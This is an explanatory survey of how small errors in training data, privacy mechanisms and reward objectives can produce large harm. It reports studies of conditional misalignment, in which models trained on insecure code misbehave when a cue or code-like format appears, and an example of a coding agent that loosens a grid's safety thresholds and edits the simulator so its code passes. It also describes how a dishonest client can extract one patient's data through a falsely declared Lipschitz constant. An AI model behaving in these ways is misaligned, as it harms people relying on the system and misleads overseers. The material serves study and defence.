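Adding good examples would be a simple fix if harm fell in proportion to the share of bad ones, and on ordinary test questions it can look like one. In datasets of 6,000 examples, Wang and colleagues saw mild misalignment once a quarter of the health advice was wrong, or once three quarters of the code was insecure.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked the usual test questions both plainly and with an instruction to format the answer like code. The table shows the share of misaligned answers.

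| Insecure code in the training data | 20% | 90% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain questions | below 0.4% | below 0.4% |
| GPT-4o, code-like format | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, plain questions | below 2.1% | below 2.1% |
| GPT-4.1, code-like format | 31.2% | 43.3% |

Even with only 5 per cent insecure code in the training data, some misalignment remained in the code-like format. Training on 10,000 good conversations after the insecure code did not remove it either. The security-course control had the same weakness. After that training, GPT-4.1 misbehaved when a question mentioned an educational purpose. These models resemble Wolf and colleagues' mixture, in which one component has almost no visible effect under ordinary prompts but dominates the output when the prompt resembles text from that component.

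Raising the share of good examples in the training data can make a model behave worse, so a smaller distance from the specification can mean greater harm. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 970 examples, in which every bad example contained a particular cue. When all the examples were bad, the model gave misaligned answers to prompts with the cue 6.7 per cent of the time, about as often as before training. When only a fifth were bad, the rate was 15.7 per cent. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the good examples, which lacked the cue, taught the model to link the bad behaviour to the cue.

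Neither the share of bad examples nor a clean result on standard questions therefore gives a general bound on harm. Removing bad examples is still worthwhile, because in the tests with insecure code the overall rate rose with their share. But a developer also needs to know what the remaining bad examples have in common, and to test the model on prompts with the same feature.

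## Privacy and secrecy

Hidden triggers are also a problem for anyone who answers questions about confidential data. Suppose a hospital lets outside researchers run programs on its patient records. A dishonest researcher can write a program that behaves harmlessly on almost every possible dataset but reveals information about one patient when run on the real records.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a widely accepted standard for such releases. It requires every answer to be almost as likely as it would be if any one person's data were different. Lange, Linder and colleagues (2023), in *Local Lipschitz Filters for Bounded-Range Functions with Applications to Arbitrary Real-Valued Functions*, represent a dataset x as a list of d entries, for example one bit per patient that is 1 if the patient has a certain illness. Two datasets are neighbours if they differ by one step in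 one entry. A randomised mechanism M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbours x and x′ and every set Y of possible answers,

P(M(x) in Y) ≤ e^ε × P(M(x′) in Y) + δ

In this definition, ε limits the factor by which one person's data can change a probability, and is not a distance to a specification. The parameter δ allows for cases that exceed this limit. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, one patient's bit can make no answer more than about 10.5 per cent more likely.

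The Laplace mechanism achieves this by adding random noise to the true value f(x). The function f has Lipschitz constant c if changing one bit never changes its value by more than c. The noise z then has density

(ε/2c) × e^(−ε|z|/c)

so its average size is c/ε. Shifting this curve by c changes its height at any point by at most a factor of e^ε, which is exactly what the definition allows when δ is zero. The number of ill patients has c = 1, so with ε = 0.1 the published count is off by 10 on average, which hardly matters in a large hospital. Suppose an observer knows every patient's bit except one, and considers 0 and 1 equally likely for that one. After seeing the count, the observer can guess the bit correctly only about 52 per cent of the time.

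### One wrong value out of 2^d

The guarantee fails if c is too small. In an example from Lange and colleagues, a client wants to know whether a person has an illness that would rule out a good insurance rate. The client submits a function that is 10/ε if the person is ill and 0 otherwise, hides it in complicated code, and claims c is 1. The curator therefore adds noise of scale 1/ε. If the client guesses "ill" whenever the answer is above 5/ε, the guess is wrong only when the noise exceeds 5/ε in the wrong direction, which has probability e^(−5)/2, or about 0.3 per cent.

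Half of this function's values would have to change to make it Lipschitz with constant 1, so a few random checks would expose it. But a client who already knows the other patients' bits can learn the target's bit with a function that has only one wrong value. Let z be the dataset in which the target is ill and the other patients' bits are as the client knows them. The client submits a function that is 10/ε at z and 0 everywhere else. Changing that one value to 0 makes the function constant, so its distance from the Lipschitz functions is 1/2^d, which is less than one in a billion for 30 patients. The real dataset is either z or the neighbouring dataset in which the target is healthy, and the client can tell which from the answer, again with a 0.3 per cent chance of error.

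As d grows, the distance falls to zero but the exposure stays the same, so the Lipschitz property is brittle under this measure. It is forgiving if we instead measure how far the change in f exceeds the permitted amount. If one bit can change f by 1.01 rather than 1, noise of scale 1/ε still guarantees privacy with parameter 1.01ε.

*Testing and Reconstruction of Lipschitz Functions with Applications to Data Privacy*, by Jha and Raskhodnikova, presents a property tester that compares a function's values on random pairs of neighbours. For the function with a single wrong value and 30 patients, fewer than two pairs in a billion show a violation, so the tester would almost certainly accept it. An exact check cannot replace the tester in general, because no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a given Lipschitz constant. For functions on finite domains, given as circuits, the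 problem is still NP-hard.

A test can still give a weaker privacy guarantee. Dixit, Jha and Thakurta (2012), in *Testing Lipschitz Property over Product Distribution*, test whether a randomised program is private. For each possible output, they take the logarithm of its probability as a function of the dataset. With δ = 0, the program is differentially private exactly when all these functions have Lipschitz constant ε. If the program passes, with high probability it protects privacy on all datasets outside an exceptional set, and the chance that the real data fall into that set is at most a chosen β. This helps if the data come from a known distribution and the client knows little about them. A client who knows all but one of the records can aim for the exceptional set.

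### What δ permits

Even a mechanism that satisfies the definition can expose people if δ is too large. Suppose a mechanism publishes each record in full with probability δ. Changing one person's record affects the output only if the mechanism publishes that record, so no probability changes by more than δ, and the mechanism is (0, δ)-differentially private. With a million people and δ of one in a million, it exposes one person on average.

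With ε = 0, the definition bounds the total variation distance between the outputs for neighbouring datasets by δ. Doing without ε and choosing a much smaller δ would make the mechanism useless. We can turn any dataset of n people into any other by changing one record at a time, so their outputs are within nδ of each other. If δ is 1/(100n), the output is almost the same whatever the data are. If δ is as large as 1/n, the definition permits the mechanism that exposes one person on average.

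The factor e^ε avoids this dilemma. Small changes in probability from many people can add up to a useful statistic, but when δ is zero, any output that is possible with a person's record is also possible without it. Designers who allow a positive δ therefore need to keep it far below 1/n.

### Filters that repair the function

Some early systems for private queries avoided the problem by accepting only programs composed of trusted functions. Others accepted any program with a declared range, forced its output into that range, and used the width of the range as the Lipschitz constant. For a count among 1,000 patients, using the width makes the noise 1,000 times as large as necessary.

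Jha and Raskhodnikova proposed a local filter instead. The curator never evaluates the submitted function f directly. The filter looks up f at a number of points and returns the value g(x) of another function g, to which the curator adds Laplace noise. The filter has to meet three conditions:

- The function g is Lipschitz, whatever f is.
- If f is already Lipschitz, g equals f, so an honest client gets the same accuracy as before.
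- The function g does not depend on the real dataset.

Without the third condition, the repair could leak information. For example, if the curator changed f only when the real dataset was involved in a violation, the client could learn something about the data from the change. With a local filter, the client could have worked out g without the data, so only the noisy value g(x) carries information about the patients.

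One of the filters that Lange and colleagues built works in rounds, for functions with values between 0 and r:

1. It looks for pairs of datasets whose values differ by more than the number of steps between them. At the start, this excess is at most r.
2. It matches up pairs whose excess is more than two thirds of the current bound, so that no dataset belongs to two pairs, and continues until it can add no more.
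3. In each pair, it lowers the larger value and raises the smaller one by a third of the bound.
4. The remaining excess is then at most two thirds of the old bound, and the next round begins.

When ε is 1, the function with a single wrong value has the value 10 at z. The first round lowers it to 6.67 and raises the value at one nearby dataset from 0 to 3.33. After about 17 rounds the excess is at most 0.01, so one bit can change the result by at most 1.01. To answer a query, the filter computes only the part of the matching that can affect the value at x. This part is limited because two datasets more than r steps apart cannot violate the rule.

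In the table, n is the number of values each of the d entries can take, and "polylog n" means a power of log n.

| Filter | Values of f | Lookups per query | Guarantee for g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jha and Raskhodnikova | any | about (log n + 1)^d | always Lipschitz |
| Lange and colleagues, in rounds | 0 to r | (d^r × polylog n)^O(log r) | constant 1.01, and an average change at most twice the minimum |
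| Lange and colleagues, single stage | 0 to r | d^O(r) × polylog n | Lipschitz, and at most twice the minimum share of values changed |

The filters in the last two rows use random numbers and can fail. If a filter fails with probability δ, the mechanism is (ε, δ)-differentially private. Making δ small adds little running time, which grows only with a power of log(1/δ). These filters also help honest clients who make mistakes, because they change a nearly Lipschitz function only a little on average. Lange and colleagues cite work that found such mistakes in privacy libraries, where Lipschitz constants were underestimated even for functions as simple as sums.

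For bits, the first filter in the table looks up essentially all 2^d values. Awasthi, Jha and colleagues (2014) proved in *Limitations of Local Filters of Lipschitz and Monotone Functions* that exponentially many lookups are unavoidable when the values have no limit. For every filter and every sufficiently large d, there is a function and a query for which the filter makes at least 2^(0.009d) lookups with a probability of at least 15 per cent. With 10,000 entries, that is about 10^27 lookups. The result holds even if the filter is allowed to return values that are off by d/402 to honest clients.

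Limiting the range to r avoids this bound, but Lange and colleagues proved that any filter still needs (d/r)^Ω(r) lookups in the worst case, where Ω hides a constant factor in the exponent. Their filters are therefore close to the best possible, and practical only when r is small.

The method also extends to functions with a wide range by using a noisy binary search. Each step tests whether f(x) is above some value v. To do this, the mechanism clips the function's values to a narrow window around v, filters the result and adds noise. For a range of size r, the search takes about log r steps and divides ε among them, so the noise is larger by a factor of about log r. When r is 1,000, the factor is about ten.

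Some ordinary statistics are not Lipschitz. If incomes have no upper limit, adding one person can change the average by any amount. The method in *Privately Evaluating Untrusted Black-Box Functions* (Linder, Raskhodnikova and colleagues, 2025) therefore evaluates the function only on the real dataset and on versions of it with up to λ people removed. If 1,000 people have incomes between 0 and 100,000, removing up to 14 of them changes the average by at most about 1,420, however rich a newcomer might be.

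One of their mechanisms, Sens-o-Matic, needs no claimed Lipschitz constant. With high probability, it returns a value between the function's minimum and maximum on these reduced datasets. Another, Subset-Extension, uses a claimed constant c. If the claim is correct on the reduced datasets, the noise is of order c/ε, the best possible. Both mechanisms protect privacy for every submitted function, even when the client's claims are false.

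The number of evaluations is again the obstacle. λ must grow in proportion to (1/ε) log(1/δ). If ε is 1, δ is one in a million and the constant factor is 1, then λ is about 14, and there are about 10^31 ways to remove up to 14 people from 1,000. Linder and colleagues prove that, in general, no mechanism with comparable accuracy for all Lipschitz functions can use substantially fewer evaluations. A hospital can therefore have strong privacy for arbitrary programs in theory, but in practice it will often have to restrict which programs it accepts.

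### Noninterference

Noninterference is a stricter rule under which secrets cannot affect what an outsider sees. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2025) attributes it to Goguen and Meseguer, who in 1982 required that a low-security user see exactly what they would have seen without the high-security user's actions. *Prophecy Variables for Hyperproperty Verification* (2022) gives a simple version in which any two traces with the same public inputs must have the same public outputs.

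No single trace can violate noninterference. If the secret is 1 and the program prints 1, the program may be copying the secret, or it may print 1 every time. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, therefore treat noninterference as a hyperproperty, which determines which sets of traces are acceptable, rather than as an ordinary specification of which traces a system may have.

They give the example of a system that prints 0, 1 or a secret bit, where the design doesn't determine which. Either output is possible whatever the secret is, so the system meets the policy that the possible outputs must not depend on the secret. If a programmer then makes the system always print the secret, every trace of the new system is also a trace of the old one. Its distance from the old system, measured trace by trace, is therefore zero, yet it reveals the secret every time.

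Removing traces from a system that meets an ordinary specification can never break the specification, since the remaining traces are all still allowed. For some secrecy rules, adding traces can repair a violation. *Generalised noninterference*, a version of noninterference for nondeterministic systems, requires that any secret inputs the system can receive be compatible with any public behaviour it can show. According to *Verifying Hyperliveness* (2020), we can repair any set of traces that violates this rule by adding the missing combinations of secret inputs and public behaviour.

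Verifiers can check the simple version of noninterference on ordinary traces by running two copies of the system side by side. Each trace then records a pair of runs, and a violation is a pair with equal public inputs but different public outputs. Distances between traces become useful again if they measure how far the two runs differ from each other.

A rule about which traces are possible also does not account for how likely they are. If the first system chooses among 0, 1 and the secret bit with equal probability, its output matches the secret two thirds of the time. The system meets the policy, yet seeing the output raises an observer's chance of guessing the secret from one half to two thirds.

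### Leaks measured in bits

Many useful programs have to leak some information. A login page, for example, must react differently to the right password, so each attempt reveals a little about it. Researchers in quantitative information flow measure how much a program leaks. In *Quantitative Information Flow and Side Channels*, Bultan (2021) bases a lecture on two papers by Geoffrey Smith (2009 and 2011) about the risk that an attacker guesses the secret in one try.

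Smith's measure compares the attacker's best chance of guessing the secret before and after seeing the program's output. The leak in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the second chance to the first, so a leak of at most k bits multiplies the chance by at most 2^k. The system that prints the secret one time in three raises the chance from 1/2 to 2/3, which is a leak of about 0.4 bits. If a password is one of a million equally likely passwords, a single login attempt raises the chance of guessing it from one in a million to two in a million, which is a leak of 1 bit.

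Averages can hide a serious leak. Suppose a program reveals an 80-bit secret completely one time in eight and otherwise reveals only that it has not done so. The attacker's remaining uncertainty, measured by Shannon entropy, averages about 70 bits, but the attacker has at least a one-in-eight chance of knowing the secret. The leak is 77 bits by Smith's measure.

The harm of a given leak also depends on how hard the secret was to guess originally. After a leak of 10 bits, a random 128-bit key is still practically impossible to guess, with a chance of 2^(−118), but the chance of guessing a random four-digit PIN rises from one in 10,000 to about one in ten.

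Small leaks can also add up. If each use of a key leaks a hundredth of a bit, 12,800 uses can leak as much as 128 bits, and the bound of 2^k then gives no protection. In some digital signature schemes, a slight bias in the random values used for signing can expose the entire key once an attacker collects enough signatures.

### Negligible statistical distance

Cryptographers nevertheless accept approximate randomness if the error is small enough. They often require the total variation distance, which they usually call "statistical distance", to be exponentially small, such as 2^(−128). If a scheme is secure with ideal random values, and each real value is within 2^(−128) of ideal given the earlier ones, then using q real values instead raises any attacker's chance of success by at most q × 2^(−128). After 2^64 values, which is more than 10^19, the increase is at most 2^(−64), or about 5 ×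 10^(−20).

This bound holds for every attack, even one with unlimited computing power. The attacker can choose what to do with the results but not the random values, and statistical distance bounds the effect on every such strategy. By contrast, someone attacking an image classifier can search for an input that it gets wrong.

With δ = 2^(−128), even the mechanism that publishes each record with probability δ would be harmless, because the chance that it exposes anyone among a million people is about 3 × 10^(−33).

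In theoretical work, cryptographers call an error negligible if, as the key gets longer, it eventually falls below 1 divided by any fixed power of the key's length. For a key of n bits, an error of 2^(−n) is negligible. If the number of uses grows only as a fixed power of n, the total error is still negligible.

Achieving such small errors also takes few extra random bits. A program that needs a random number from 0 to 5 but has only random bits can read the bits as a whole number and take the remainder after division by 6. With three bits, the remainders 0 and 1 each come up a quarter of the time and the other four an eighth of the time, so the statistical distance from a fair choice is 1/6. Each additional bit roughly halves the bound on this distance, and 128 additional bits, or 16 bytes, bring it below 2^(−128).

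The calculation assumes that the bits are random. If a faulty chip produces the same bits every time it starts, the real distance is close to 1, and the 16 extra bytes do not help.

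## Nearly correct objectives under strong optimisation

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and learns to choose those that earn the most reward. Developers can seldom write down a reward that covers everything they want, so they often train a separate model to predict the reward, for example from people's choices between pairs of answers. This reward model is the proxy objective, which the system maximises in place of the true one. Errors in the reward model can lead the system to a worse policy, and regret measures how much worse that policy does than the best policy, judged by the true objective.

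A system that maximises a proxy tends to select outcomes that the proxy overrates, much as an attacker searches for inputs that a classifier gets wrong. It therefore matters a great deal whether the proxy's errors are small everywhere or only on average.

### Rewards that are close everywhere

Let R be the true reward for each action in each state, and R̂ the learned one. Suppose the two never differ by more than ε. A reward t steps ahead has weight γ^t, so replacing R with R̂ changes the total reward of any policy by at most

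ε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε/(1 − γ)

Now compare the policy that is best for R̂ with the one that is best for R.

1. Judged by R̂, the first policy does at least as well as the second.
2. Judged by R instead, the first policy's total may be lower by up to ε/(1 − γ), and the second's may be higher by the same amount.
3. The regret is therefore at most 2ε/(1 − γ).

This harm curve is proportional to distance, with L = 2/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, the regret is at most 0.2. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, the total can be as high as 100, so the regret is at most 0.2% of that maximum. The bound still holds under more powerful optimisation because the first step already assumes a perfect optimiser.

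### Rewards that are close on average

Developers cannot check a reward model on every possible answer, so they measure its average error on a dataset. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "error-regret mismatch" for cases where a reward model has low average error but still produces a policy with high regret. This happens mainly because optimisation changes the system's behaviour and leads it into situations that were rare in the data.

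Lukas Fluri's summary of the paper gives an example in which developers train a reward model to score refusals above harmful answers. Harmful answers come in many styles, and some, such as those with a cat emoji in place of every space, will hardly appear in the training data. If the model wrongly gives these answers a high reward, its average error barely changes, but a chatbot trained to maximise the reward may learn to write them.

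Let D be the distribution of state-action pairs in the training data. Regret runs from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst, and error is measured as a share of the range of R. D is safe for error ε and regret L if every reward model whose average error under D is at most ε leads only to policies with regret below L, and unsafe otherwise.

The positive theorem says that if D gives every state-action pair a positive probability, then for any L above zero there is some ε above zero for which D is safe. It is enough that

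ε < (1 − γ)/√2 × (range of J / range of R) × D_min × L

where J is a policy's total reward and D_min is the probability of the rarest pair. The rarest pair matters because an average error of ε allows an error of up to ε/D_min there. Putting that figure into the bound for uniform errors gives the same formula with 2 in place of √2. Fluri and colleagues proved the slightly better version and showed that nobody can improve it by more than a factor of √2.

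With a million equally likely pairs and an allowed regret of 0.1, ε must be below about 7 × 10^(−8) even in the most favourable case, where (1 − γ) times the ratio of the ranges is 1. A chatbot can give far more than a million different answers, most of them much rarer than one in a million.

If developers fix ε in advance, many data distributions are unsafe. A distribution is unsafe if some policy has regret of at least L and its state-action pairs together make up less than ε of the data, because a reward model can then rate those pairs above all others while being right about everything else. In some environments no distribution is safe. If there are at least 1/ε bad policies, no two of which share a state-action pair, the data cannot cover all of them well. With ε = 0.01, a hundred such policies are enough, and each could be a different style of harmful answer.

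For small environments, Fluri and colleagues can compute exactly which distributions are safe, but only if they know the true reward. Their worst-case analysis also shows only that a bad reward model could have a low average error, not that training is likely to produce one. Fluri expects deep learning to do better than the worst case, and calls the results "weak evidence" that current techniques are not ready for high-stakes use.

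### One wrong outcome on a railway

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) leave out the training data and ask which objectives could pass a given test. In their simplest model, the world has a finite set X of possible states. Humans give each state a value from 0 to 1, and so does the agent. The agent passes the test if its values differ from the human values on at most a share β of the states.

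An agent's values are catastrophic if expected human value falls to its minimum as optimising power grows, whatever the starting probabilities and the method of optimisation. If humans consider no state perfect and do not value all states equally, catastrophic values can pass the test exactly when β is at least 1/|X|. In the proof, the agent gives the worst state a value of 1 and agrees with humans about all the others. If β is below 1/|X|, the test permits no disagreement.

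Humans who regard several states as perfect are a little safer. With n such states, and at least three different values overall, the threshold rises to (n + 1)/|X|. The agent must then also undervalue every perfect state, because otherwise some optimiser could choose one of them.

In one example, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction. Both trains can go straight, either can turn alone, or both can turn and crash. Humans value these four outcomes at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0. The agent's values are the same, except that it values the crash at 1.

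A Boltzmann optimiser multiplies the starting probability of each outcome by e^(kg), where g is the agent's value for that outcome and k is the optimising power, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The results below assume that all four outcomes start equally likely.

| Optimising power k | 0 | 1 | 10 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a crash | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.70 | 1 |
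| Expected human value | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0 |
| Expected human value if the agent had the right values | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

Twenty switches would have more than a million settings, so the test would have to rule out disagreement on even one setting in a million.

Cross and colleagues also consider a continuous world, such as one described by the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. The two value functions are continuous, and each reaches both 0 and 1. The test requires the probability that they differ by more than α to be below β. Catastrophic values can pass this test however small α and β are. The construction starts with the human value function and adds a thin spike that reaches 1 at the worst state and a second spike that drops to 0 elsewhere, changing the rest of the function only slightly.

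A limit on the error at every state would exclude such spikes. If the agent's values are within α of human values at every state, the state the agent values most is at most 2α worse, by human values, than the best state. But testing a sample of states cannot establish this limit for the untested states, unless something limits how steeply the values can change between states.

Cross and colleagues say that their catastrophic proxy is "not particularly natural", and that they have not shown how likely training is to produce one. They considered assuming that training favours simple functions, but the probability of catastrophe then depends on the language used to measure simplicity, and the choice of language can make it as high or low as one likes.

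### Gains that turn into losses

In the four-state railway, even weak optimisation does harm, because the error affects one of only four states. In a larger world, the same kind of error can go unnoticed for a long time. Suppose a network has a million settings. One causes a crash, which humans value at 0 and the agent values at 1. The agent and humans agree on the values of the rest, which are spread evenly between 0 and 0.9.

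| Optimising power k | 0 | 10 | 50 | 100 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a crash | 0.000001 | 0.00002 | 0.007 | 0.66 | 1 |
| Expected human value | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.30 | 0 |

Up to about k = 45, more optimisation makes things better, and anyone who watched only the average would probably continue.

This rise and fall is one form of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) looked for it by training policies in small simulated environments, such as grids and decision trees, on proxy rewards at various distances from the true one. In 19.3 per cent of their experiments, the true reward first rose and then fell as they optimised the proxy harder.

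*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that, however few bits of information the designer provides about the true reward, there is a proxy that improves on the starting point when optimised to a limited degree. The theorem assumes only that some of the best uninformed policies may turn out better than others. It does not specify when the designer should stop optimising.

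They also prove a lower bound on the number of bits needed to make a very capable agent safe:

(1/p) × (V log₂(V/v) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − v)))

Here V is the lowest acceptable value, and v is slightly above the average value that results from maximising an arbitrary reward. Each outcome has some probability, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring it about, and p is the largest of these probabilities. With V = 0.5, v = 0.01 and p of one in a billion, the bound is about 2.3 billion bits, or 290 megabytes.

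That would be manageable, but Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be far larger. Each outcome in their model is a full record of future events, which might take terabytes to specify. The designer would also need to cover millions or billions of outcomes, since most would turn out to be unattainable. However, the theorem assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. An extension in the same paper allows groups of outcomes with equal values, but the groups are still independent. Real reward models can generalise more widely, so the theorem does not show how much data they need.

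One of their examples shows how competence can make a flawed objective dangerous. A coding agent maintains the software of an electricity grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It then changes the simulator so that the code still passes. An agent that acted at random would struggle to get any code change accepted.

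### Distances that bound regret

A small uniform error guarantees low regret, but regret can also be low when the uniform error is large. For example, a learned reward that is always exactly twice the true reward can differ from it greatly, yet both have the same best policy. A better measure of error would ignore differences that do not change the best policy.

Karwowski and colleagues measure the difference between two reward functions as an angle. They write each reward function as a list of numbers, one for each action in each state. They describe a policy by a second list, which records how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The policy's total reward is the sum of the products of matching entries. They then remove the part of each reward function that adds the same amount to every policy's total, and measure the angle between what remains. The angle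 is zero exactly when both reward functions rank all policies in the same order.

This angle belongs to a family of distances called STARC metrics. According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), a small STARC distance is necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret. Any other distance with this property differs from it by at most constant factors.

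An earlier distance called EPIC lacks this guarantee. *STARC* (2023) explains that EPIC does bound one form of regret, but not regret relative to the total reward at stake. The difference matters when the choice of policy has little effect on total reward. If the best and worst policies differ by 0.01 in total reward, a guarantee that the loss is at most 0.02 allows even the worst policy.

These results are consistent with those of Fluri and colleagues, because a low average error on training data does not ensure a small STARC distance. Computing the distance also requires knowing the true reward, so researchers can use the distance to compare training methods in experiments where they set that reward themselves. A developer cannot simply measure the distance for a real chatbot.

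The angle between the proxy and true rewards also helps explain why the true reward rises and then falls. Training moves a policy roughly in the direction that increases the proxy fastest. If the angle is below 90 degrees, the true reward also rises at first. Eventually the policy reaches a limit, for example because it already takes some action every time and can't take it more often, so it has to change direction. Each new limit turns it further from its original direction, and at some point the true reward may start to fall.

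Suppose a developer knows that the angle between the proxy reward and the true reward is at most 30 degrees. Any step less than 60 degrees from the proxy's direction then raises the true reward, so the developer can stop training when the next step's angle from the proxy would exceed 60 degrees. Karwowski and colleagues derive an early-stopping method that provably avoids the fall in true reward. Stopping this early can also miss further gains, because the true reward might have kept rising.

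### Objectives that leave something out

Sometimes a proxy is wrong because it omits something people care about. The philosophical argument that human value is fragile relies largely on such examples. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the world as a list of attributes, and people want more of each one. The proxy includes only some of these attributes, and limited resources force trade-offs between them.

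"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves in its first theorem that if optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its lowest possible value there. If one were any higher, the system could lower it and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes.

In their example, a website recommends content. Its true value is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The squares of the attributes can add up to at most 100. Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero, and that the proxy is revenue plus engagement. The site starts with 3 each for revenue and engagement and 6 each for diversity and well-being, a total of 18. The best possible state has 5 for each attribute, a total of 20. Maximising the proxy raises revenue and engagement to about 7.07 each but cuts the other two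 to zero, so the total falls to about 14.1.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives conditions under which every incomplete proxy eventually does unlimited damage. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or very bad, and at least one attribute the proxy omits must be able to fall far enough.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth (2026) argues that this condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the lowest possible values may prevent the damage. If the website starts with 3 for every attribute, its total is 12, and maximising the same proxy raises it to 14.1. The condition is too strong because it excludes every value function with a limit on how bad things can get, even though proxies can fail for those functions too.

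Neth proposes two other conditions. Under "Minimal Balance", the best possible states each have at least one unmentioned attribute above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then never leads to the best outcome. Under "Actual Balance", some unmentioned attribute is above its minimum now, and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. Maximising the proxy then ends in a worse state than doing nothing.

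In the example, a website with no diversity can reach a total of at most 17.3. Actual Balance therefore holds if the site starts at 18, but not if it starts at 12. Both conditions concern only the end of the process, not how long the proxy remains useful.

A proxy that includes every attribute can also fail. Cross and colleagues study agents whose values rise with every attribute humans care about, but which may trade the attributes off differently than humans do. If the set of possible attribute levels is bounded, such an agent can reduce human value to its level at any state where raising one attribute means lowering another. In the website example, a proxy that weights revenue 100 times as heavily as each of the other three attributes leads to a total of about 10.3, which is worse than the result of leaving two attributes out. Human value can fall to its absolute minimum only if the set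 of possible states has an unusual shape.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The first is for the agent to hold constant every attribute the proxy omits. If the proxy matches true value for the remaining attributes, any increase in the proxy also increases true value. The second is for people to keep updating the proxy so that it covers the attributes that matter most at the time. This works if the agent wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to respond.

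Neth objects that these remedies require people to measure the same things they found too hard to measure when they chose a proxy. People could instead stop optimising when true value starts to fall, which requires only knowing whether it is rising or falling. As with low-stakes decisions, this works only if people notice the harm before it becomes serious and irreversible.

### Penalties for leaving a reference policy

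When developers train a language model with human feedback, they usually also penalise it for departing from a reference model, often the model as it was before this stage. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(P/Q) over the new model's outputs, where P and Q are the probabilities that the new model and the reference model give to an output.

Fluri and colleagues prove that if the reward error is small enough, a penalty of this general kind guarantees a better result than the reference policy, unless the reference policy is already optimal for the penalised true reward. But the error may again have to be impractically small. If every prompt has some bad answer that the reference policy is unlikely enough to give, a reward model can be accurate on the reference policy's answers and still lead to high regret. Language models easily meet this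 condition because they give most of their probability to a tiny fraction of possible answers.

Whether the KL penalty helps also depends on how likely very large reward errors are. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy reward as the true value plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that its probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

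For example, suppose the reference policy's proxy reward exceeds t with probability 1/t², for every t above 1. Rewards above a million then have probability 10^(−12). Suppose a new policy raises this probability to 10^(−4) and otherwise behaves as before. Its average proxy reward is more than 100 higher, but its KL divergence from the reference policy is only about 0.0017. If the extreme rewards are due to errors, the true value hardly changes, because 9,999 outputs in 10,000 are as before.

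This trick is impossible with light tails. If the proxy reward is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, a divergence of 0.0017 allows its average to rise by at most about 0.06. Kwa and colleagues also prove that, with light tails, weakening the penalty makes the true value grow without limit, provided that the error is independent of the true value and the true value has no upper limit.

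They then examined two open reward models. On answers written by a chat model, the rewards were roughly normally distributed, which suggests light-tailed errors. A deliberate search for high-reward text found nothing that a policy could exploit while keeping KL divergence low. Using the best result in 1 per cent of answers would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03 and produced a KL divergence of more than 13.

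This is good news for those two models, but in practice errors are probably not independent of true value, and future reward models may have heavier tails. Developers can prevent this failure by capping the reward. A cap would not help with the railway agent, whose values already never exceed 1.

### Quantilizers

A quantilizer limits optimisation more directly. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presents quantilizers as Jessica Taylor's alternative to agents that maximise. It illustrates what can go wrong with maximising by describing an agent that tries to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash.

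A q-quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as the actions that people usually take. It ranks them by the proxy and picks at random from the top share q, in proportion to their base probabilities. No action can then become more than 1/q times as likely as before. If every action has a cost of zero or more that the proxy may ignore, it follows that

expected cost ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under the base distribution

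Suppose one in a million human actions causes a market crash. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer's action causes a crash with probability at most one in 10,000, however inaccurately the proxy scores crashes. A small KL divergence does not guarantee such a limit. In the heavy-tailed example, the new policy made extreme outputs 100 million times as likely.

Quantilizing can work well in the million-setting railway. If all settings are equally likely at the start, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks from the 10,000 settings that the agent rates highest. One of them is the crash, and the others have human values of at least 0.89. Expected human value is about 0.895, slightly higher than the Boltzmann optimiser achieves at any power. But with q at one in a million, the quantilizer can only pick the crash.

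Choosing q therefore requires some idea of how harmful the base distribution's mistakes are. If people cause a disaster with one action in 100, the bound on the probability of disaster for q = 0.01 is 1, which guarantees nothing. A quantilizer also cannot find solutions that are very rare in the base distribution, which limits its value for problems that people do not know how to solve.

The bound weakens further if an agent quantilizes each step separately. Suppose a disaster takes three unusual actions in a row, and people choose each with probability one in 1,000, independently of the others. Its base probability is one in a billion. If the agent quantilizes whole plans with q = 0.01, the disaster's probability is at most one in 10 million. If it instead quantilizes each action separately, each can become 100 times as likely, and the disaster's probability can rise to one in 1,000.

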